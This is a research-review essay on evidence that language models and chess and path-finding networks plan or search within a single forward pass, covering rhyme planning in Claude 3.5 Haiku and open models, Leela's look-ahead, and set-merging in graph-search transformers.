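Newer models can do much more without writing out intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition math problems when it had to answer immediately. It solved 51% when filler tokens, such as a row of consecutive numbers, came before the answer, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Earlier tests had found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

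Filler tokens give a model more positions but no more layers. They are part of the input, so the model processes them all in parallel, and the longest chain of computation still passes through each layer once. The improvement from filler tokens must therefore come mostly from additional parallel work, which scoring candidates at spare positions would require.

But the extra positions could also hold parts of a single calculation, such as the terms of a sum. Repeating the problem several times raised Opus 4.5's score to 51% as well, perhaps because the model had already read the whole problem when it processed the later copies. The result shows that recent models can use spare positions, but not that they put candidates there. GPT-4-turbo's failures are therefore still a poor guide to current models.

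### Two possible endings for a line of verse

The best-known evidence that a language model represents several unwritten candidates comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Its most likely second line ended with "like a starving rabbit".

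A model could write such a line by improvising until the last word and only then looking for a rhyme, which is what the researchers expected to find. To check, they used a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that reproduces what the model's MLPs compute, using features that people can often interpret.

On the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the rhyming sound of "it", the last word of the first line, had activated them. The researchers then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, at one token at a time. This changed the final word of the second line only when they did it at the newline.

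The planned ending also affected the words before it. When Haiku chose "like", the "rabbit" features on the newline were promoting features for comparisons, which suit a phrase such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku wrote different words that led towards "habit". The researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After the opening "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced a line about a meadow's "verdant green".

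Haiku therefore represents at least two candidates here and can use either. It is less clear whether it scores them against each other. The strength of each feature behaves somewhat like a score, because suppressing the stronger candidate leads the model to use the other. But the strength might reflect only how readily the rhyme brings up each word, just as a person can list words that rhyme with "grab it" without judging any of them. The word "carrot" presumably favours "rabbit" over "habit", which would amount to judging how well each word fits. However, the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe has no separate step that compares the two.

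Suppression is also a blunt test because it removes "rabbit" as a competitor to "habit". Researchers could instead weaken "rabbit" gradually and leave "habit" alone. If the ending switched at about the point where "habit" became stronger than "rabbit", while both were still active, this would be much better evidence that the model compares them.

Neither ending seems to depend on the other's score, since the same rhyme features activate both. The words before the ending do seem to depend on which ending is stronger. Haiku moves towards "like a" when "rabbit" is stronger and towards something else when "habit" is, so the selected ending affects which words become candidates next. This could be score-guided expansion spread over several forward passes, with the model first selecting an ending and then generating the words that lead to it. To meet the definition, however, a change in the relative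 strength of the two endings would have to redirect the line while both remained represented. Removing one ending is not enough to show this, because it changes the set of candidates as well as their scores.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They present their examples as proof only that the mechanism exists in certain contexts.

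### Planning with a single target or a sound

A model can represent a future word without having several to choose from. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct.

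In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted features for "an". Setting these planning features to zero made the model worse at producing "an", while multiplying them by five helped models correct many of their misses. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", the default. This is look-ahead, because the future noun affects the present word. But a single planned noun is enough to produce this effect, and the circuit Hanna and Ameisen describe for this sentence contains no competing noun.

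Unlike Claude Haiku, the Qwen-3 models usually began the second line of a couplet with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of that line, features that track verse structure caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. The model represented a sound such as "-ayed" in two parts, one for the vowel and one for the final consonant.

A sound like this is a condition the last word has to meet. Like a threat in chess, it rules out most options without listing the ones that remain. The model can then choose among the remaining words at the output, where it scores the whole vocabulary anyway.

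To test whether these features control the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen weakened them at the end of the first line and added the features from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. The words before it also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model did contain a feature for a specific word slightly ahead of time, such as "night" before "in the night", which would be planning over a phrase, again towards one target.

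### Which models use the newline

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the newline mechanism in more models, using simpler techniques. They found that steering can change a coming rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models. This shows that researchers can influence the choice in advance, but it doesn't show how many options the model had considered.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what a model's activations contain with what the model uses. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from the activations at a single position. In the largest models of three families, the activations at the newline contained considerably more information about the coming rhyme than those at the first word of the next line. They then replaced the newline's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme and let the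 model write the second line.

Among the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline to choose a rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, attention heads moved the information to the newline, and from then on changing the newline's activations could change the rhyme. Five heads accounted for about 90% of the effect of replacing all of the newline's activations at the best layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B continued to rely on the last word of the first line, even though probes could read the rhyme from their newlines.

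Small models seem to behave like those two. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, so any change in the fourth line's rhyme would come from that word. Jacopin swapped the newline's activations between the paired poems at every layer of Gemma 2 2B at once, and the rhyme barely changed.

| Model | Edit before the rhyming line | Lines that took the new ending |
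|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Add a feature for another end word | 70% of 25 poems |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replace the newline's activations at the best layer | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Replace the newline's activations at any one layer | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Replace the newline's activations at any one layer | Almost none |
| Gemma 2 2B | Replace the newline's activations at every layer | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no edit |

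The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Haiku experiment counted a specific word while the others counted any word with the new rhyme. The figure for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error of about 15 points. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model shows the effect but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

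Ma and Rui's results suggest that planning at the newline occurs in at least one open model, but they don't add evidence that a model scores several candidates. Swapping all the activations at a position transfers everything there, so it can't show whether the position held one planned word, a list of scored words or only a sound. Even if several words were found at the newline in the Qwen and Llama models, they would not count as scored candidates, because these models don't use that information for the rhyme.

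### Search in the early layers of small models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) proposes that transformers can search for a rhyme within 16 layers but need more layers to commit to one. It compares Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26.

The proposal rests partly on applying a model's output step to its intermediate layers to see which tokens rank highest there. In Llama, rhyming words appeared at around layers 11 to 14 and were gone by the last layer, layer 15. In Gemma, they appeared at layer 14 and remained through the last layer. Llama also rhymes less reliably than Gemma. Jacopin interpreted this to mean that both models search but only Gemma retains the results.

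He also had Gemma complete ten couplets with some of its layers switched off. It rhymed in two with all layers running, and in none with layers 22 to 25 off. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. But Gemma rhymed in eight when only layers 24 and 25 were off, so layers 22 and 23 seem to matter for producing the rhyme.

None of this tests whether the words compete. Applying the output step to any layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, so several related words will often rank highly together while a prediction is still forming. Rhyming words at layer 12 could be candidates the model is comparing, or side effects of a rhyme feature that promotes them all. Jacopin did not change the score of one such word to see whether another appeared, so the experiments don't show score-guided expansion either.

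The depth threshold is also uncertain because the two models differ in training data, tokenizers and attention design as well as in number of layers. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin reduced the claim to a hypothesis that needs testing on models that differ only in depth.

Some separate evidence supports the idea of commitment. Adding a contradictory feature in Gemma's last three layers, at up to twice the strength of the original commitment, did not change the chosen word. If the choice is made before those layers, an experiment would have to alter a candidate's score in an earlier layer.

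Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and added one for "around", at each token of an unfinished poem in turn. Steering at the last token raised the probability of "around" as the next word to 46%, while steering at any earlier token left it near 0.00000005. This resembles Haiku's result in that a single position controls the rhyme, but here that position was the token immediately before the missing word, whereas in Haiku it was the newline, a whole line before the rhyme.

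In later experiments on four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the features that Jacopin edited were inactive at the position where the edit worked. The model had not been representing "around" there as a candidate, at least not through that feature, so the edit pushed the output directly towards the word rather than raising its score in an existing comparison. When Jacopin made the same edit at the newline and let Gemma write the whole line, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", and the rhyme at the end stayed much as it was. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

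Jacopin doesn't take this as a refutation of the work on Haiku, a far larger model. In Haiku, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before anyone edited them, so changing their relative strength could still show whether the model compares the two words.

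## Chess networks that choose a move in one pass

Researchers who look for competing candidates in a language model first have to guess what the candidates are. In chess, a short program can list every legal move, so it is easy to build a system that is certain to score each candidate once. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built one that plays very well (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024).

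### Scoring every legal move

Their largest network is a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one legal move, and estimates the player's chance of winning after that move. A separate program lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each, and plays the move with the highest estimate:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat Q(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the position, $a$ ranges over the legal moves, and $\hat Q$ is the network's estimate.

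A position with 30 legal moves takes 30 forward passes, and no pass uses the result of another, so this is one-shot scoring. However, the loop over the moves and the choice of the highest score both happen outside the network. In each pass the network receives one candidate and returns one estimate, so it never compares candidates. The system's success shows that a single round of scoring can produce strong chess, but not that a network can learn to run such a round internally.

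The network learned its estimates from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches a tree of moves. Ruoss and colleagues collected positions from 10 million human games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time.

On the website Lichess, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76%. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33%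 of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain this score.

A network might still look ahead within one pass by working through likely replies before it returns its estimate. Ruoss and colleagues raise this possibility when they compare networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. These results are weak evidence for or against look-ahead, because the deeper networks were also narrower and the network with four layers did worse than the one with two. The leveling off after eight layers is still what we would expect if the network used a few serial steps and did not benefit from more.

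### The argument over "without search"

Ruoss and colleagues first called their paper "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". In the revised version of October 2024, they changed the title and claimed only that the system uses no explicit search when it plays. "Amortized" in the new title means, as in Beren's distinction, that the network runs a function it learned earlier.

Yoav Goldberg (2024), in a critique of the paper, points out that the training data took a great deal of search to produce. By his estimate, Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds. This is a good reason not to conclude that the network learned chess by watching games, which was Goldberg's main concern, but it doesn't show that the trained network searches. A program could look up Stockfish's answers in a table without doing any search of its own, even though search produced those answers.

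Goldberg's other objection is that the final program does use search. Stockfish's scores treat every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it takes. In one game, the system could have forced mate in three moves but chose a mate in five, because both had the highest possible score. It might switch to another winning plan on the next turn, and in principle it could keep switching and never win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule that if the top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish agrees, the system plays Stockfish's choice among them. Goldberg is correct that this makes the program use search, but the rule applies only when the game is nearly won, so it can't explain how the system reaches winning positions against grandmasters.

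A variant of the system raises a harder question. Here the network rates positions instead of moves. A program makes each legal move on a copy of the board, has the network estimate the opponent's chances in the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\min_{a}\ \hat V\big(T(s,a)\big),$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. A chess programmer could reasonably call this a tree search that stops after one move, since it generates the positions one step ahead, evaluates them and takes the best.

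If the estimates were perfect, however, the two versions would always agree, because the player's chance of winning after a move is one minus the opponent's chance in the position it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = 1 - V\big(T(s,a)\big).$$

The versions differ in whether the program or the network computes the position after the move. Both fix the candidates in advance and score each once, which is one-shot scoring. Both therefore count as search under the lower threshold but not under the higher one. To call only the second version a search, we would need a different criterion, such as whether the system explicitly constructs future positions.

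Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that take a position and directly output a probability for every possible move. This is the only one of their designs that chooses a move in a single pass. In a comparison of small networks, this design solved 65.7% of the puzzles, against 77.5% for networks that rated positions and 83.3% for networks that rated moves. Most of the difference may come from the training data. Every position supplies about 30 scored moves but only one best move, so the networks that rated moves had far more training examples.

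The Leela Chess Zero project responded to the paper in a February 2024 blog post. Its chess engine, Leela, normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the post compared the networks alone with the new transformer on tactical puzzles. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the strongest Leela networks did better than the transformer and an older one did about as well. The transformer was therefore not the only network that could play well without tree search.

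Ruoss and colleagues' measurements give some idea of what each kind of search adds. They tested Leela and AlphaZero, an earlier program from DeepMind, in three forms. In the first, the network outputs a move in a single pass. In the second, a program applies the network to the position after each legal move and uses only its estimates of those positions. The third is the full engine, which uses a tree search guided by scores.

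| Program | Move from one pass | Position after each move, scored once | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 Elo, 56.1% of puzzles | 1992 Elo, 82.0% | 2470 Elo, 95.6% |
| Leela | 2292 Elo, 88.6% of puzzles | 2418 Elo, 95.9% | 2858 Elo, 99.6% |

A single round of scoring makes both programs stronger, and a tree search guided by the scores helps them a good deal more. But the table doesn't isolate the benefit of this guidance, because the tree search also looks further ahead and runs the network hundreds of times per move, compared with about 30 times for a single round.

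### Future moves inside Leela

Leela's policy network, which outputs a move in one pass, is a better place to look for internal search. Jenner and colleagues studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A bot using a slightly smaller version, without tree search, reached a Lichess rating of over 2600.

In Leela's network, each of the 64 squares is a token with its own residual stream. In the last step, the network computes a score for every pair of starting and landing squares, and the software discards the pairs that aren't legal moves. In this sense, Leela scores all its moves at once, just as a language model scores its whole vocabulary. But it is trained to predict how often a tree search would visit each move, so its output is closer to one of DeepXube's policies than to a set of ratings.

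Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions that seemed to require it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, because such a puzzle was probably too easy. They also discarded puzzles in which the large network gave any of these moves a probability below 50%. For some experiments, they required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious as well. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

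In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues call these the first, second and third moves. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the network should contain information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be on h4, where the rook lands.

To test this, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move without changing the small network's output much. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. They measured the patch's effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives the correct first move.

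At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55. They excluded the landing square of the first move and the square they had altered because both were bound to matter.

An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to carry this information to where Leela uses it. The head often reads from the third move's landing square and writes to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight between these squares to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all the other weights to zero instead had a much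 smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the lines on which one type of piece moves. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do once it arrived.

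Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first move's landing square and the network's activations. Its accuracy was 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, because information about a specific future move affects the present one. In Daniel Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none even after the filtering.

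### One line or several

Jenner and colleagues avoid the word "search" because they looked only at puzzles with one clearly best line. They needed such puzzles to know which square to patch and what the probe should predict. If the opponent has two good replies, the right third move depends on which one the opponent chooses. But the filter removes the positions that would be most informative about search. When only one line is worth following, a network that follows a single line and a network that compares several will both show activity along that line.

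In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner describes how Leela could look ahead without comparing lines. It might examine one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a move that generally looks safe. Or it might start from an attractive checkmate and look for moves that prepare it, instead of checking where several first moves lead. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the published experiments can't show this.

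This suspicion comes partly from an unpublished trial that Jenner described to Filan. In a few puzzles, either of two first moves started a winning sequence. When the researchers intervened on one of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects added together. Jenner thinks the network computes something like a logical "or", or a maximum.

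We would expect a maximum from a system that scores both lines and takes the better one. If the lines have values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the position is worth $\max(v_1, v_2)$, and lowering one value changes nothing as long as the other stays high. The trial therefore suggests that Leela's evaluation draws on both lines rather than only one.

But an estimate that only adds up evidence can behave the same way. Suppose the log odds of winning start at −3, and each mating pattern on the board adds 6. The estimated chance of winning is then over 99.9% with both patterns, 95% with one, and 5% with neither. No step compares two values. The second pattern adds little because the first already brings the estimate to 95%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

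Even a true maximum wouldn't show how the network produced the two lines. It could have scored both in one round, expanded both without using any scores, or expanded the second only after scoring the first. The trial also measured Leela's evaluation of the position, not its choice of move. Jenner told Filan that the researchers had tried it only briefly, because it is hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

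Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found a way to do this for a related case. He searched the Lichess database of about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how play would continue after each. The two lines also had to use different squares. This left 609 puzzles, none of which ended in checkmate.

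Cruz then patched squares from one line and measured the effect on the other. Disrupting the first move of line B made Leela more likely to choose line A, as expected, but disrupting the third move of line B often had the same effect. Head L12H12 also carried information from the third move to the first within each line, without mixing the two lines. The network therefore seems to represent both lines and to use a future move from each when it chooses.

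It might do this without comparing the lines anywhere before the output. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the final raw scores of the two first moves, and we ignore the rest, the log odds of choosing A are

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B.$$

Anything that lowers $z_B$ makes A more likely, even if the network computed the two scores independently. So Cruz's result fits well with one-shot scoring in which look-ahead helps determine each move's score. It also fits score-blind expansion, in which the network generates a continuation for each first move regardless of that move's score.

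The result isn't evidence of score-guided expansion, because Cruz chose positions in which the two first moves were almost equally attractive. A network that extended only its best moves would probably extend both.

Cruz also found signs of look-ahead beyond the third move. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice in most types of puzzle, and the seventh move had a small effect in some. In some puzzles, Leela's attention head L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move to the first. A program that passes values back up a tree would send them through the third move. The head can skip that step, which saves layers but looks less like the standard calculation.

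Another difference is that a tree search has to consider the opponent's best reply, whereas Cruz and Jenner et al. both found that patching the squares of those replies had little effect, except where the player's own moves used the same squares. Cruz's probes could find the replies in the activations, so Leela may use them less directly. Jenner et al. suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

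### Patterns that span several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post doubted that the results show even look-ahead. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8, a bishop or queen covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as when an enemy bishop can drop back and block the check. The commenter calls this multi-move pattern recognition. Such a network's choice of move would also depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would impair its play as it does Leela's.

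On this view, the test is how the network handles new combinations. A network that looked ahead would find the bishop's defence even if no training game had contained it, while one that relied on patterns would miss it. Jenner replied that the distinction is a matter of degree, since a network might learn one mate on h4, all mates on the h-file, or all rook mates. The same attention heads are active in many different positions, which he took as evidence of a fairly general mechanism. Cruz also concedes that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

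The critic then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from real games and are designed to be hard to guess. The critic started with 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, removed those with unusual rules or faulty solutions, and then kept only those with exactly one winning move. This left 1,895 problems, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

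Leela's policy network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate puzzles. Overall, it solved long mates more often than short ones, although long mates are usually harder for a person who works out each line or a program that searches a tree.

Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning, which the critic used for a second test. A player who has found a forced mate should be nearly certain of winning. But Leela's estimate averaged about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of the mate's length, and about 30% in those it failed to solve. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to almost zero even though Leela had picked the winning move.

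The low win estimates are stronger evidence than the finding about length. As the critic also points out, the first moves of short problems are probably more surprising because the composer has fewer later moves in which to be clever, and this could explain the finding about length. The low win estimates are harder to explain another way, since the policy and the win estimate come from the same 15 layers. If those layers had found a forced mate, we would expect both outputs to reflect it. In most of these problems, Leela probably chose the right move without establishing that the move won.

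Jenner largely accepted this. He thought the compositions were so hard that Leela often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. He and his colleagues had used the small network to exclude such cases. If Leela finds a move that a weak network can't, that is better evidence that Leela detected the tactic. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected problems on which networks of this kind do badly.

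Both results can be true because the two sets of positions are so different. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela was confident of each correct move in the solution, while the critic's problems include many that Leela didn't understand. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, though it could contribute occasionally. Jenner thought "ruled out" was too strong, but found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

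The compositions therefore limit how often Leela can be doing a reliable search of any kind, but they don't help us choose between the four patterns in the remaining cases. A low win estimate could come from direct mapping, a single round of inaccurate scores, or an expansion that stops before it reaches the mate.

### How the preferred move changes from layer to layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how Leela arrives at its move. They applied its output step to the activations after each layer (numbered 0 to 14), as Jacopin did with rhymes, and let the resulting players compete.

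| Output taken after | Elo in the tournament |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the last | 2268 |

The network's top-ranked move often changes between the early layers and the final output. In one puzzle, the top move was a simple capture in the early layers, a check in layer 9, and a quiet rook move in layer 12. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, ranked first only in the final output. Across many positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

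The output step scores every legal move at every layer, so a move that first ranks highest at a later layer had already been scored at earlier ones. This sequence therefore doesn't show a search that tries one move after another. The researchers also didn't test whether later layers use these intermediate rankings. The changes show only that Leela's ranking shifts between layers, which could happen under any of the four patterns.

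In some puzzles, a middle layer of Leela ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead.

The network still looked ahead in these positions. The researchers repeated the earlier experiments and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square still mattered, L12H12 still carried information from it, and a probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and only the final MLP displaced it.

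Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same shift, it also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so bolder play alone will solve more of them. Still, the experiment shows that look-ahead is only one of several influences on a move's score, and that a general preference can outweigh it.

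Leela would often have avoided these mistakes if it had scored the resulting positions. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, its win estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. This helps explain why, in Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Leela solved more puzzles when a program applied it to the position after each move than when it chose in one pass. The program adds a round of evaluation that a single pass apparently does less well.

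The order in which the network computes moves and scores is also evidence about whether scores guide its look-ahead. In the simplest kind of score-guided expansion, the network would first rate the knight sacrifice highly and then work out what follows it. Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's square already matters at layer 10. Applying the output step at that layer still gives weak play, and many puzzles are not yet solved. So in many puzzles the follow-up probably appears before the first move has a high score. This favors an expansion that doesn't wait for scores, or a pattern that includes both moves from the start.

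But the output step might miss a score that the network stores in another form in its middle layers. A more direct test would be to swap the scores of the two first moves around layer 8, in positions like Cruz's. These experiments on Leela patched squares, cut connections between squares and shifted general preferences, but none altered a score in this way, so they don't show whether Leela's scores ever determine which moves it examines next.

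## Step-by-step expansion in path-finding and Sokoban networks

The clearest cases of iterated expansion come from networks trained on path-finding puzzles. When a network finds a path through a graph (a set of points with one-way connections between them), researchers can work out which points it has linked together after each layer. It is harder to tell which lines of play a chess network is extending, because they don't appear in its input and could take many forms inside it.

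In 2024, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer that finds paths in binary trees. They described backward chaining, in which the network starts at the goal and repeatedly steps back to the preceding point until it reaches the start. Only one connection leads into each point in a tree, so the network takes several steps in order but follows a single candidate and never has to choose between branches.

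### Sets that grow with every layer

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used graphs in which several routes can lead to the same point. Each input listed the connections in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. Finding a proof from simple rules is the same task. If Alice is a mammal, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver, then the next step in proving that Alice can shiver is to show that she is warm-blooded.

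The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps a solver has to trace before it can tell the right first step from the wrong ones. Graphs generated by a simple random process rarely require much look-ahead. A six-layer network trained on such graphs solved 93% of the puzzles at a look-ahead of four but only 26% at five. Another six-layer network, trained on an even mixture of look-aheads up to 20, solved at least 96% at each.

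If each layer followed one connection, six layers could not look 20 steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues propose that the vector for each point stores the set of points reachable from it. In each layer, attention at a point $v$ reads the vector of some point $u$ that is already in $v$'s set, and adds $u$'s set to $v$'s own:

$$R_\ell(v) = R_{\ell-1}(v) \cup R_{\ell-1}(u), \qquad u \in R_{\ell-1}(v).$$

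For example, a chain of nine points might start with each point's set extending only one step. In the first merging layer, point 1 reads point 2, so its set extends to point 3. In the same layer, point 3 reads point 4, so its set extends to point 5. In the second layer, point 1 reads point 3 and reaches point 5, while point 5 reaches point 9. In the third layer, point 1 reads point 5 and reaches point 9, which is eight steps away. A network that added one connection per layer would need seven layers to extend its reach from one step to eight.

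| Layers after the start | Reach when sets merge | Reach with one connection per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 128, on a long enough chain | 8 |

Merging is fast because the network does the same work at every point simultaneously, including points that turn out not to matter. When the computation at point 1 depends on what lies beyond point 5, the network has already worked that out.

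Doubling is the most that merging can achieve. In the network trained on the even mixture, about 70% to 85% of the merges combined the largest sets available at that layer. Training put little pressure on the network to do better, because it had more layers than it needed for a look-ahead of 20.

To check that the network works this way, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to find the ones that affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each of those weights depended on. For the same network, they could trace an unbroken series of merges from the points on the route to the answer in at least 92% of the examples at every difficulty. In an untrained network, they could do so in at most 5%. They caution that the trained networks may also use other methods.

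This is iterated expansion, because each layer builds its sets from those of the layer before. But as Saparov and colleagues describe it, each point's set grows according to the connections in the graph, not how promising any route looks. The network can score each neighbour of the start yes or no by checking whether the goal is in that neighbour's set, but this score doesn't affect how the sets grow. Researchers could test this by changing the goal and keeping the graph the same. The answer should change while the sets stay the same.

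The result complicates the view that search has to be sequential. If scores have to guide the expansion, this network is not searching, even though it traces routes systematically through almost any graph. It does qualify if search only requires building later candidates from earlier ones, but it can do this in few serial steps. Three layers of merging cover an eight-step route, and the network never visits the points along it one after another. A threshold that required one serial step for each step of the plan would exclude the network because it needs fewer. The lower threshold counts it as searching only because it scores the neighbours of the start and picks one, so that threshold would also count a network that scored those neighbours from memory without tracing any routes.

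### Discovering a strategy is harder than running it

Training networks to do this gets harder as the graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each graph size, and the share of successful runs fell towards zero as they increased the maximum size to 50 points. Larger networks, with up to 60 million parameters, did not reliably need less training on graphs of 31 points. Letting the networks write out their search step by step made the task easier to learn, but training was still difficult on larger graphs.

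The even mixture of difficulties had also made learning easier. A network can learn from the easy puzzles to look two steps ahead, then extend the method to harder ones. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed this help by training each network on puzzles of a single depth. Each graph was a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from the start and the goal at the end of one. The network had to name the first point on the branch that leads to the goal. All the branches look alike near the start, so a network can beat random guessing only if it traces the whole path between the start and the goal.

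Training typically went through two stages. The networks first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is correct 25% of the time when there are four branches. Each network then either learned the whole multi-step strategy and reached nearly 100% accuracy, or memorized the training graphs and stopped improving on new ones. Networks took longer to learn the neighbour rule when there were more branches, and greater depth prevented them from learning the full strategy.

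| Model | How the researchers taught it the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

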